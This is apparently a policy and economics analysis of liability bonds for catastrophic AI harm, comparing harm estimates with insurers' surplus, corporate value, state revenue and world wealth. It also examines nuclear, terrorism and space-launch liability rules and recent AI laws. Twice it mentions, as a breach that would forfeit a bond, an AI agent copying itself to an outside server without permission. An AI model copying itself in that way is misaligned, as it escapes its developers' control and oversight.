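Governments have paid when companies could not, as Japan did for TEPCO, and many existing rules rely on governments to cover losses above a fixed sum. A state can pay far more than a company because it can tax everyone within its borders. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, but it spent about $7.0 trillion and borrowed the difference, so it had no surplus to draw on.

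Borrowing lets a state spread a sudden loss over decades. A $10 trillion loan at 4% interest costs $400 billion a year, or about 8% of federal revenue. The limit is what lenders think future taxpayers will repay. If a state can raise its taxes by T a year, and T grows with the economy, the new debt it can support is given by the same formula as for output lost forever:

D = T/(r − g)

American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so a permanent tax increase of 3% of GDP would bring in $900 billion a year. At an interest rate two percentage points above the growth rate, that revenue would support $45 trillion of new debt, on top of the roughly $30 trillion the government already owes the public.

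A catastrophe would reduce this capacity. If GDP halved and frightened lenders demanded an interest rate five percentage points above the growth rate, the same tax increase would support only $9 trillion of debt. The amount available to lend is also limited. The world invests about a quarter of its output, or some $32 trillion a year, so a state could borrow more than that in a single year only if people everywhere also cut their consumption.

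COVID-19 gives some indication of how much governments can spend in an emergency. The US Government Accountability Office counts about $4.6 trillion of federal spending on pandemic relief. The International Monetary Fund put support by all governments at $16.9 trillion by September 2021, including $6.1 trillion of loans, guarantees and similar help that governments expected to recover partly. Governments have spent more relative to GDP during wars. US federal spending exceeded 40% of GDP at the height of the Second World War, and 40% of today's GDP would be about $12 trillion a year. The pandemic and wartime figures describe countries whose farms, factories and tax offices still worked.

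### Why printing money doesn't cover a loss

A government that borrows in its own currency can have its central bank create money. It can therefore always pay a debt fixed in that currency, however large, but the new money doesn't replace lost goods.

Suppose a village has $100 and produces 100 loaves of bread a day, which sell for $1 each. A fire destroys half the ovens, leaving 50 loaves a day. The government prints $50 to compensate the owners of the burned ovens. If people spend all $150 on bread, a loaf now costs $3. The owners' $50 buys 16.7 loaves, and everyone else's $100 buys the other 33.3. The village still has 50 fewer loaves than before the fire, and the new money has only changed how the remaining loaves are divided.

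New money can increase output if people and machines are idle, because extra spending gives them work. That is partly why central banks created so much of it in 2020, when many healthy people had lost their jobs. By June 2022, though, American prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, partly because spending had recovered faster than supply. After a disaster that had killed workers and destroyed power stations, much less capacity would be idle, so most of the new money would raise prices rather than output.

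Taxes and borrowing can move a loss from the victims to taxpayers and lenders. This is worth doing because a family suffers more from losing a $300,000 home than a million taxpayers do from paying 30 cents each. It stops working when the loss is so widespread that few unharmed people are left to share it.

### The wealth of the whole world

The outer limit on any bond is everything that people own. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2025* implies that personal wealth totaled about $470 trillion at the end of 2024 across 56 countries and territories, which hold most of the world's wealth. The McKinsey Global Institute, which also counts some wealth outside households, estimated about $600 trillion for the same year. The lower figure is less than four years of world GDP.

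Nobody could pledge a large part of the world's wealth. Much of it is homes that people live in, and a forced sale of half the world's houses would find almost no buyers. The total already includes the shares of AI developers and insurers, so their capital can't be added on top. It also counts government bonds as their owners' wealth, although taxpayers owe that money.

A share or an office building is valuable because people expect to earn income from it. A collapse of the world economy would destroy that income, and the asset's value with it. A bond backed by the world's assets would therefore be worth least when it was most needed, as would a bond made up of the developer's own shares.

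Governments, like companies, can't absorb every loss. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments should act as insurers of last resort for AI and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk. One reason he gives is that a government that would have to pay for a disaster saves money by preventing it. He adds in a footnote that this reason doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against them too.

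## Setting the harm figures against the capital

Dividing the dollar value of a harm by the size of a pool of capital gives the number of such pools needed to fund a full-value bond. A ratio below one means the pool is large enough, at least in theory.

The smallest pool in the table below is the $20 billion that Trout considers the most any company can insure. American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of $1.30 trillion in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C insurers post strong underwriting gains through first half of 2026* (2026). Apple was the most valuable American company on November 20, 2026, at $5.08 trillion, according to CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation*. Federal revenue for fiscal 2026 was $5.4 trillion, according to UA.News' *CBO estimates October US deficit at $409 billion* (2026). The four wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth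 Report 2026* (2026) add up to $518 trillion across 56 markets. Those markets hold over 92% of the world's personal wealth, so world personal wealth is below about $563 trillion.

The two prices per death are the OECD's world average and DOT's value for the United States. The pandemic figure uses Lloyd's average scenario. The row for permanent collapse assumes a loss of $100 trillion a year and a discount rate one percentage point above the growth rate. The figure for future generations counts 3 quadrillion lives at $50,000 each.

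| Harm | $20 billion of coverage | US insurers' surplus | Apple's market value | US federal revenue | World wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths at $2.7 million ($2.7 trillion) | 135 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 1 million deaths at $14.2 million ($14.2 trillion) | 710 | 11 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| Output lost in a pandemic ($13.6 trillion) | 680 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| All output lost forever ($10 quadrillion) | 500,000 | 7,700 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 19 |
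| Everyone alive at $2.7 million ($22 quadrillion) | 1.1 million | 17,000 | 4,300 | 4,100 | 42 |
| Everyone alive at $14.2 million ($116 quadrillion) | 5.8 million | 89,000 | 23,000 | 21,000 | 220 |
| Future generations ($150 quintillion) | 7.5 billion | 115 million | 30 million | 28 million | 290,000 |

Only five of the 35 ratios are below one. Three of them compare a million deaths or a pandemic with everything that people own. The other two compare a million deaths, at the lower price, with Apple's market value and with federal revenue, and neither pool is really available. In fiscal 2026, the federal government spent $1.9 trillion more than its revenue and paid $1.14 trillion in interest on its debt. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports that it borrowed more than $100 billion a week in October.

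Apple's owners couldn't turn $5.08 trillion of shares into cash at that price either. Such a figure can also shrink fast, as it did for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Falls Behind Alphabet, Loses $2.3 Trillion In Market Value*, the company was worth nearly $5.7 trillion in early October 2026 and about 41% less by November 20, although its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. A bond backed by Nvidia shares would have lost two-fifths of its value in about seven weeks without any disaster.

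Better data on capital would hardly change the table. The *2025 annual property and casualty and title insurance industries analysis report* (2026), from the association of American insurance regulators (NAIC), puts the surplus at $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025, within 3% of Verisk's later figure. The discount rate matters far more, but even a rate five percentage points above growth leaves the cost of permanent collapse at $2 quadrillion, almost four times the world's wealth.

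### How many deaths the capital would cover

The same division can be turned round to give the number of deaths that each sum would cover in full.

| Capital | Deaths at $14.2 million each | Deaths at $2.7 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (upper estimate for a first AI catastrophe bond) | 35 | 185 |
| $20 billion (most that one company can insure) | 1,400 | 7,400 |
| $1.1 trillion (US insurers' surplus in 2023) | 77,000 | 407,000 |
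| $5.08 trillion (Apple's market value) | 358,000 | 1.9 million |
| $518 trillion (world wealth) | 36 million | 192 million |

The insurers' surplus has grown to $1.3 trillion, which raises the number of deaths it could cover from 77,000 to about 92,000. At the American price per death, everything that people own would cover the deaths of about 0.4% of the world's population.

The same capital would cover more deaths if the bond only had to pay what courts award. In most American states, a lawsuit over a death mainly compensates relatives for the income, services and companionship they lose. It doesn't compensate the victim for losing her life, which is a large part of what the VSL measures. Punitive damages can push an award higher, but many awards are well below $14.2 million. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, which worked outside the courts, paid an average of about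 $2.1 million per death. At that average, $20 billion would cover about 9,500 deaths.

A regulator who wants the bond to deter harm shouldn't use these lower prices, because a company would then ignore the part of the harm that courts leave out. Even at these prices, a full-value bond against extinction would be impossible, because the deaths of everyone alive, at $2.1 million each, come to $17 quadrillion, or 33 times the world's wealth.

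Suppose the regulator goes much lower and uses $50,000 a life, less than 1/280 of the American value. The total for everyone alive is

8.2 billion × $50,000 = $410 trillion

That is 79% of the world's personal wealth, so the bond is barely possible by this measure. But much of that wealth is houses and land. Financial wealth, such as shares and bank deposits, was $333 trillion in 2025, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in InvestmentNews' *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub* (2026). Pledging all of it would leave the bond $77 trillion short.

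The break-even price is the world's wealth divided by its population, or about $63,000 a life. At any higher price, a bond covering everyone's death would exceed the world's wealth. Even $50,000 is too high if two companies could each cause extinction, since each would have to post $410 trillion and the two bonds together would exceed that wealth.

### Why more fundraising can't close the gap

A bond must consist of something that the poster or a backer owns or will own, so no bond can be larger than W, the value of everything that anyone can pledge. If H is greater than W, a full-value bond is impossible, however willing investors are and however well the regulator designs the scheme.

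The limit is lower if the disaster also destroys assets. If a fraction k of the pledged wealth W keeps its value afterward, victims can collect at most kW. A collapse that halved the value of the world's assets would leave $259 trillion.

A disaster could exceed the limit without killing anyone. If the discount rate is one percentage point above the growth rate, permanently losing just over 4% of world output costs as much as all personal wealth. If the discount rate is five points above, the loss would have to be about a fifth of world output.

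After extinction, k is zero, because assets have no value without people and nobody is left to claim them. The bond also adds no deterrence. Suppose an investor has $1 billion in a developer's bond and $9 billion elsewhere. If everyone dies, she loses her life and all $10 billion, just as she would if none of it were in the bond. Making the bond ten times as large doesn't change this, so a bond can deter extinction only if the poster can lose it for something that happens earlier, such as a forbidden training run or an agent copying itself without permission.

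### The cost of locked capital

Money in escrow has a cost even if no harm ever occurs. Suppose a developer's investors expect 9% a year and the escrow account earns 4%. The bond then costs the developer 5% of its value every year:

- A $20 billion bond costs $1 billion a year.
- A $1 trillion bond costs $50 billion a year, most of the $60 billion profit that Meta made in 2025.
- A $14.2 trillion bond, enough for a million deaths, costs $710 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made about $390 billion in 2025.

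A $22 quadrillion bond would cost $1.1 quadrillion a year, almost nine times world GDP.

This cost depends on H and not on p, so it is the same whether the developer is careful or reckless. If the yearly chance of a million deaths is 0.1%, the expected harm is $14.2 billion a year, and locking up the bond costs 50 times as much. A project with yearly benefits of $100 billion would be worth having despite the expected harm, but its developer would abandon it because the bond costs more than that. Locking up the money costs society less than it costs the developer, since an escrow account that holds government bonds is lending to the government, but the developer decides based on its own cost.

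### Promises larger than the capital behind them

Insurers routinely promise more than they could pay at once because they rely on most claims being independent, but a bond against one large event falls due all at once. If insurers guaranteed a $14.2 trillion bond with their $1.3 trillion surplus, victims would collect about nine cents on the dollar, and everyone else with a claim on those insurers would collect nothing.

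Such a guarantee would also underprice the risk, because it moves the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer. The insurer's shareholders can lose only what the insurer owns, so the insurer has reason to charge for about 9% of the expected harm and to inspect its client only as carefully as that share justifies.

Backing many bonds with the same capital helps when many companies need bonds. If ten developers could each cause $10 billion of harm, and disasters are rare and independent, a guarantor with $20 billion could back all ten bonds, which total $100 billion. That saves most of the cost of locked capital, but the guarantor's capital still has to exceed the largest single bond. It also has to cover ordinary disasters, for which Verisk's models give average insured losses of $171 billion a year worldwide.

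### Pledges of future income

A company can pledge income it hasn't earned yet. But a listed company's market value already includes the profits investors expect, so adding future income to Apple's $5.08 trillion would count that income twice.

The objection has more force against using world wealth as the limit. Personal wealth doesn't include future wages, which make up most of the income people will ever earn. Individuals can't sell their future wages outright, but governments can tax them. A permanent American tax increase of 3% of GDP would support about $45 trillion of debt if the interest rate were two points above growth, enough for some three million deaths at $14.2 million each. If every government did the same, the tax would raise $3.8 trillion a year and support

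$3.8 trillion ÷ 0.02 = $190 trillion

which covers about 13 million deaths at the American price or 70 million at the world average. Governments wouldn't need to borrow it all at once, because they could pay victims' families over decades.

That makes full compensation conceivable for some very large disasters, provided the economy survives them. It doesn't help with a global collapse, because the collapse that triggers the payment also destroys the income meant to fund it. The pledge fails even though a claim on all future output is worth as much on paper as the loss of that output, since the same formula gives both. If taxpayers guarantee the bond, the developer has no more to lose than before unless the government charges the developer for the risk.

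### A stake larger than the gain from misconduct

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that a bond doesn't have to match the harm. Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a safety rule and loses its bond with probability q if it does so. Breaking the rule doesn't pay as long as

qB > G, or B > G/q

The bond needed to deter a violation depends on how much the violation saves and how likely inspectors are to catch it, not on the size of the harm. If skipping a test saves $1 billion and inspectors catch half of all violations, any bond above $2 billion is enough, even if the test is meant to prevent extinction. If inspectors catch only one violation in 20, the bond has to exceed $20 billion.

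This is a good reason to attach bonds to breaches, but doing so gives up the main advantage of the full-value rule, that the regulator needs to estimate only H. Here the regulator has to know which acts are dangerous, how much each is worth to the developer and how often inspectors will notice. A developer that obeys every rule and causes a disaster anyway forfeits nothing. The gain from a breach can also be enormous when companies are racing each other. If skipping a round of tests would raise the value of a $1.75 trillion developer by 10%, and inspectors catch half of all violations, the bond has to exceed $350 billion, well above Anthropic's estimated $237 billion in cash.

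Economists have long studied stakes of this kind in employment, where a worker might post a bond and lose it if caught shirking. *The Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Herriges, Shogren and Govindasamy, 1993) drew on that research. In the 1991 working paper behind it, Shogren and colleagues identify three obstacles: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

Govindasamy points out in *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures* that the moral hazard is on the government's side. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds can profit by accusing honest workers of shirking, and a government can profit in the same way by falsely accusing companies. The temptation grows with the size of the bond, and seizing $1 trillion would have covered more than half of the American deficit in fiscal 2026. A neutral escrow agent would help, as would a rule that forfeited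 money goes to victims instead of the treasury.

Liquidity constraints are a smaller version of the problem in the ratio table. Workers often can't afford to post a bond, and Govindasamy found that the same difficulty makes bonds much less attractive for farms, whose runoff pollutes rivers. Even a solvent, careful farmer may have no spare cash. Legal restrictions could matter for AI too. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that make a party forfeit far more than the harm it caused, so a company probably couldn't be made to forfeit $350 billion under a private contract for skipping a test if nobody was hurt. A statute might require the forfeiture, but the company would surely challenge it as an excessive fine.

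Shogren and colleagues also consider substitutes from the workplace. One is the efficiency wage, which is higher than what the worker could earn elsewhere, so losing the job is a penalty. A valuable license that the regulator can revoke would work similarly for a developer and would lock up no capital. Another is pay that starts low and rises with seniority, which lets workers build up a stake they couldn't post at the start. A developer that paid $10 billion a year into escrow at 4% interest would have $120 billion after ten years. But its stake would be smallest in the first years, and the danger could come then.

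A third substitute is a tournament, in which the regulator ranks firms and rewards or penalizes them accordingly. Govindasamy shows that a tournament can be as efficient as a pollution tax when firms are indifferent to risk. It also requires less information than a bond. Tournaments work better for runoff, where many farms each add a little, than for catastrophe, where the safest of five developers may still be far too dangerous.

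### Harms that a full-value bond can cover

A full-value bond remains practical when the possible harm is limited to a sum the poster can raise. For example, an operator might give an AI agent access only to one account containing $50,000. If that restriction holds and the agent can do nothing worse than make a wrong payment, a $50,000 bond covers the harm. The same approach can work for harm of up to about $20 billion, or 1,400 deaths at the American price, if a company has enough cash or can get the largest insurance policies.

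Above that, only a few companies could post the money themselves. Alphabet's cash at the end of 2025 would have covered about 8,900 deaths, and Anthropic's $237 billion would cover about 17,000, but neither company would have money left to run its business. No developer could post a bond for hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths, though governments could promise compensation, and nobody could post one for a global collapse or extinction.

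Worst-case bonds appeal most when an activity has no precedent. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that nobody can construct a probability distribution from a history that doesn't exist, and that the only evidence comes from experiments carried out in advance. Basing the bond on the harm H seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't require the probability p. But without precedents, nobody can rule out very large values of H either, and one credible route to extinction is enough to make the bond larger than anyone could post.

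A developer could still qualify by showing that its system can't kill more than 1,000 people, which would lower the bond to $14.2 billion. Otherwise, the requirement works as a ban, because nobody could afford the bond. Smith notes in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* that a large enough bond affects who can afford to undertake an activity at all. A regulator who wants a ban can impose one directly, without having to defend a dollar figure for human extinction.

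## How existing rules set a sum below the full harm

American law already permits activities whose worst accident would cost more than the responsible company could pay, without requiring a bond for the full amount. Nuclear law requires as much insurance as the market will sell, makes reactor owners share the next part of the loss, and caps what they owe beyond that. Space launch rules count only losses above a minimum probability. Both approaches produce a definite sum without pricing the whole catastrophe, but each weakens the company's incentive to take care in a different way.

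### The layers of nuclear liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The act covers damage to the public in layers. The sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

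| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.8 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the total | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed sum |

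The $500 million is the most liability insurance that a reactor site can buy commercially, so it reflects what insurers will sell rather than how much harm a reactor could cause. An average site pays about $1.5 million a year for it, or 0.3% of the coverage.

Reactor owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount. If damages exceed $16.3 billion, the act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't name a source of money.

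No U.S. accident has come near the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. They paid quickly, and according to the NRC, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. For the Fukushima accident in Japan, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

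The limits also depend on how the law classifies a reactor. Six of NuScale's proposed 77-megawatt reactors at one plant would need a single policy of at most $74 million and would owe nothing to the shared layer, because each is below 100 megawatts. The government would pay damages above the policy, up to a total of $560 million. None of these amounts is calculated from the harm the six reactors could cause.

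### The dispute over the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents and so leave that cost out of the price of electricity. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of money, while ordinary lawsuits might pay them later or not at all. In return for the cap, owners accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release. The industry still considers the cap a condition for building any new reactor.

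In a made-up example, a company is worth $20 billion, including $5 billion for its only reactor. Each year, the reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that destroys the plant and does $90 billion of damage to the public. Damage above the cap would be $73.7 billion, or an expected $737,000 a year that neither the company nor the rest of the industry pays for. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected amount would be $7.4 million a year, several times the average insurance premium.

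But the company could never have paid most of that. After losing its reactor and paying its $166 million share, it would have about $14.8 billion left, so the cap saves it an expected $148,000 a year. The rest of the "subsidy" exists because the company can't pay damages beyond its assets, and repealing the cap wouldn't recover it.

Now suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of the accident. These are its yearly benefits, leaving aside any cut in the insurance premium:

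| | Value of halving the chance |
|---|---|
| To the public | $450,000 |
| To the company, if it could lose everything it owns | $100,000 |
| To the company under the cap | $25,800 |

The reactor itself accounts for $25,000 of the $25,800. The company's share of the damages adds only about $830, because the owner of the failed reactor pays the same amount per reactor as the owners of the other 94. The critics are therefore right that the cap weakens the motive to take care, here by about three-quarters. But even without the cap, the company would turn down most of the precautions that are worth their cost to the public, so those precautions depend on the NRC's safety rules.

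The defense is strongest for the shared layer. If this company had only its own wealth and the $500 million policy, victims could collect at most about $15.5 billion, and victims of a smaller company could collect much less. With the shared layer, they can collect $16.3 billion whoever owns the reactor. A law could keep that layer and drop the cap, and victims in this example could then collect about $31 billion. It is hard to know whether anyone would still build reactors on those terms, because Congress has always extended the act before finding out. The current extension runs to the end of 2065.

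The contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites stand to pay even less in damages, because the government fully indemnifies them, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Instead, the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal charges.

Nuclear law would be an awkward model for AI. A requirement to buy all the insurance on the market would produce a small sum, since the largest policy sold specifically for AI errors covers only $50 million. Such a rule requires the least coverage for the risks insurers understand least. The shared layer works partly because it is spread across 95 reactors. Five AI developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, and raising $15 billion would require $3 billion from each.

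### Terrorism insurance

The terrorism program was a response to the sudden loss of coverage after September 11. According to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), insurers realized they didn't have the data to model or price an attack, so many sharply raised their premiums or excluded terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer businesses the coverage and committed the federal government to reimbursing insurers for part of their losses.

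The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) sets out how a claim would work:

- The Treasury certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses.
- Insured losses from terrorism must pass $200 million for the year.
- Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums on the types of policy that the program covers.
- The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that.

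The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act caps combined payments by the government and insurers at $100 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. If an attack caused $150 billion of insured losses, businesses would bear the last $50 billion themselves unless Congress stepped in.

Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of losses, all insured by companies with combined premiums of $50 billion, and each insurer's losses exceed its deductible. The insurers pay $10 billion in deductibles and a fifth of the other $20 billion, for a total of $14 billion. The government pays the remaining $16 billion, then has to recover 140% of that, or $22.4 billion, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. If the losses were spread evenly over the whole market, the government would pay nothing, because the deductibles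 would total about $63 billion, based on eligible premiums of $314.1 billion in 2024.

So for many attacks the program is closer to a forced loan from taxpayers than to a gift. However, the government charges nothing in advance. It has never paid a claim, and the Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023.

The case for the federal terrorism insurance program is that coverage disappeared without it and became widely available with it. This is reasonable evidence, but insurers have more data and capital than they did in 2002, and about a quarter of stand-alone terrorism policies in 2024 fell outside the program. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether private coverage would survive on its own. Congress seems unwilling to let the program expire at the end of 2027, as scheduled. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize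 Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that the Senate had voted on September 28 to extend it until 2034. The House had passed a different version in June, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

A free government backstop for terrorism insurance has a modest effect on incentives because terrorists cause the harm, and no premium will deter them. The backstop may lead a few owners to put up towers in exposed places, but it changes little else. An AI developer controls the risk it creates, so the same arrangement would do more to reduce care. Trout and colleagues include government backstops among the possible arrangements for the most extreme AI risks, and they suggest that the Federal Insurance Office commission models of AI catastrophes as part of the terrorism program. The existing program would cover few of those catastrophes. It doesn't cover accidents,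 and insurers' own policies may exclude nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, leaving no insured loss for the government to share.

### Maximum probable loss in space launches

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also tells it how much liability insurance to hold. The sum is based on the maximum probable loss, the largest loss whose probability is above a cutoff. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility* sets the cutoff at 1 in 10 million for harm to the public and 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property and personnel.

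FAA (2021), a report to Congress, describes the calculation. A computer simulates thousands of ways the rocket could fail, each with its own probability. For each failure, it predicts where every fragment lands and how many people are killed or seriously injured. The FAA combines the results to find the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on, then finds the number of casualties at the cutoff probability. It multiplies that number by $3 million and adds an estimate of property damage calculated in a similar way.

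The figures in this table are invented, but they give a sum close to a typical one.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many, per launch | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 300 | 1 in 100 million | $900 million |

Before property damage, the maximum probable loss is $90 million. The accident with 300 casualties is too rare to count.

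The $3 million figure dates from 1988. Juries then often awarded around $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and officials chose a higher figure to be cautious. Consultants later suggested roughly doubling it. The FAA rejects using the value of a statistical life here because the insurance has to pay legal claims, which is a fair reason unless the sum is also meant to deter harm.

The FAA also can't require more than $500 million of insurance for harm to the public or $100 million for government property, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost. If Congress appropriates the money, the government pays up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (about $3 billion by 2016) of the public's claims above the required insurance. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. The government's promise was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the annual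 defense bill included an extension to September 2028.

Unlike the nuclear layers, the sum the FAA requires depends on the danger of the particular activity. A company that launches over the ocean instead of a town needs less insurance. Companies would have a stronger incentive to reduce the danger if they could see how the FAA reaches its figures. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a committee drawn from the aerospace and aviation industries complained that the agency had refused it full access to reports by the agency's contractor.

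The committee also wanted to move the cutoff for harm to the public to 1 in 1 million. It noted that required sums are often around $100 million and argued that $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable and probably unobtainable across the industry. In the table, its proposal would reduce the sum from $90 million to $30 million, though the rockets would be no safer. The cutoff determines who bears the rare losses, and the committee's members would gain from the proposed change.

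### How a cutoff treats extinction

The rule can be written as

MPL = the largest loss L for which P(loss ≥ L) ≥ c

where c is the cutoff. If the chance of extinction is below c, the size of that harm never enters the answer. Adding all future generations to it, or leaving them out, changes nothing.

Suppose a regulator applied the space rule to an AI system that has a 1-in-20-million chance of killing everyone and can do no other harm. At the FAA's figure of $3 million per death, 8.2 billion deaths come to $24.6 quadrillion.

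| | Rocket in the example | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $71 | $1.23 billion |
| Expected harm from losses rarer than the cutoff | $9 | $1.23 billion |
| Required insurance | $90 million | $0 |

The cutoff excludes about an eighth of the expected harm from the rocket and all of the expected harm from the AI system. The rocket's share is small because a falling rocket can hit only so many people, so the excluded accidents aren't vastly worse than the ones counted.

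If the chance were 1 in 5 million, the maximum probable loss would rise from zero to $24.6 quadrillion, and the $500 million ceiling would apply. So the space rule would require either nothing or $500 million against extinction, depending on whether the estimated chance was above or below 1 in 10 million. Many people who worry about AI put the chance far above that threshold, and on their estimates the rule would require $500 million regardless of the exact probability.

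A developer could also stay below the cutoff by dividing its work. The cutoff applies to each launch separately, but a thousand launches that each carry a 1-in-20-million chance of disaster together carry a chance of about 1 in 20,000. A developer that needed a separate license for each model, customer or month of use could hold a thousand licenses without having to insure any of them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the cutoff to everything the developer does in a year.

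### Thresholds in AI laws and proposals

The death and dollar figures in the main American laws on advanced AI are easy to mistake for bond amounts. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for other states to adopt.

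| Law or proposal | Deaths or injuries | Property damage | Required insurance or bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None |
| Model bill | At least 100 people killed, or at least 500 substantially injured | More than $1 billion | None |

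Harm needs to reach only one of the numbers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require the harm to have come about in certain ways, such as through help with making a biological weapon. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. The model bill also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and it counts harm from all of a developer's models over 12 months as well as harm from a single event.

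These thresholds decide which events a law applies to, so they mark the smallest catastrophe, while a bond has to be sized to the harm that could occur beyond that point. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, 100 deaths cost $1.42 billion and a million deaths cost $14.2 trillion, yet both meet the model bill's definition. A regulator who set a bond at the $1 billion in these laws would cover less than a hundredth of one percent of the larger harm. The fines don't make up the difference, since SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a company with billions in cash.

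The model bill makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and, unlike Price-Anderson, puts no cap on damages. If several developers contributed to a model, victims can collect the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can claim shares from the others. A developer can't use contracts to pass the liability on to its customers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that making developers liable without proof of negligence would give them a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The argument is sound for harms that a developer can pay for, and victims would no longer have to prove negligence using evidence that only the developer holds. But the paper also describes harms so large that no insurer could absorb them, and the bill doesn't require developers to set aside any money. For those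 harms, the developer's wealth, rather than a limit set by a legislature, would cap what victims could recover.

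## Sizing the bond to expected harm

A developer that could never pay for all the harm of a catastrophe may still be able to pay for the expected harm, pH. If the deaths of everyone alive are valued at $116 quadrillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected harm of $116 million, a small fraction of the cash that the largest AI companies hold. Several writers have proposed charging for expected harm instead of the whole harm, through fees, insurance, damages or fines. Whether the company then bears the full cost of the risk depends on when it loses the money.

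### Fees and bonds of the same size

Suppose the harm H is $100 quadrillion and its probability p is 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $10 trillion. A company that pays a $10 trillion fee regardless of what happens afterward bears the whole expected cost of its project. It will go ahead only if it expects to gain more than that.

A $10 trillion bond that the company loses only if the catastrophe happens is far weaker. The company has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing it, so the expected loss is

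p × pH = p²H = 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

When a bond is set equal to the expected harm, the probability of catastrophe, p, counts twice, first in the size of the bond and then in the chance of losing it. The expected loss from forfeiting the bond is therefore only p times the expected harm, and it covers a smaller share of that harm when the catastrophe is rarer.

| Probability of catastrophe | Fee of pH | Expected loss from a bond of pH |
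|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 quadrillion | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | $1 billion | $10 |

In the last row, the company posts $1 billion and expects to lose $10. Locking up the money costs far more but, as with a full-value bond, taking more care doesn't reduce that cost unless the regulator lowers its estimate of p. For the expected forfeiture to equal the expected harm, the bond would have to equal H, as it does under the full-value rule.

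A bond can be smaller than H if the company loses it for a dangerous breach, such as letting an AI agent copy itself to an outside server. Let p now be the chance that the breach ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that inspectors detect the breach in time to collect the bond. The breach causes an expected harm of pH and costs the company an expected qB. The two are equal when

B = pH/q

If the breach has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is $116 billion at the American price per death. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond should be $233 billion, just under Anthropic's estimated $237 billion in cash. With a 5% chance of detection, it should be $2.3 trillion.

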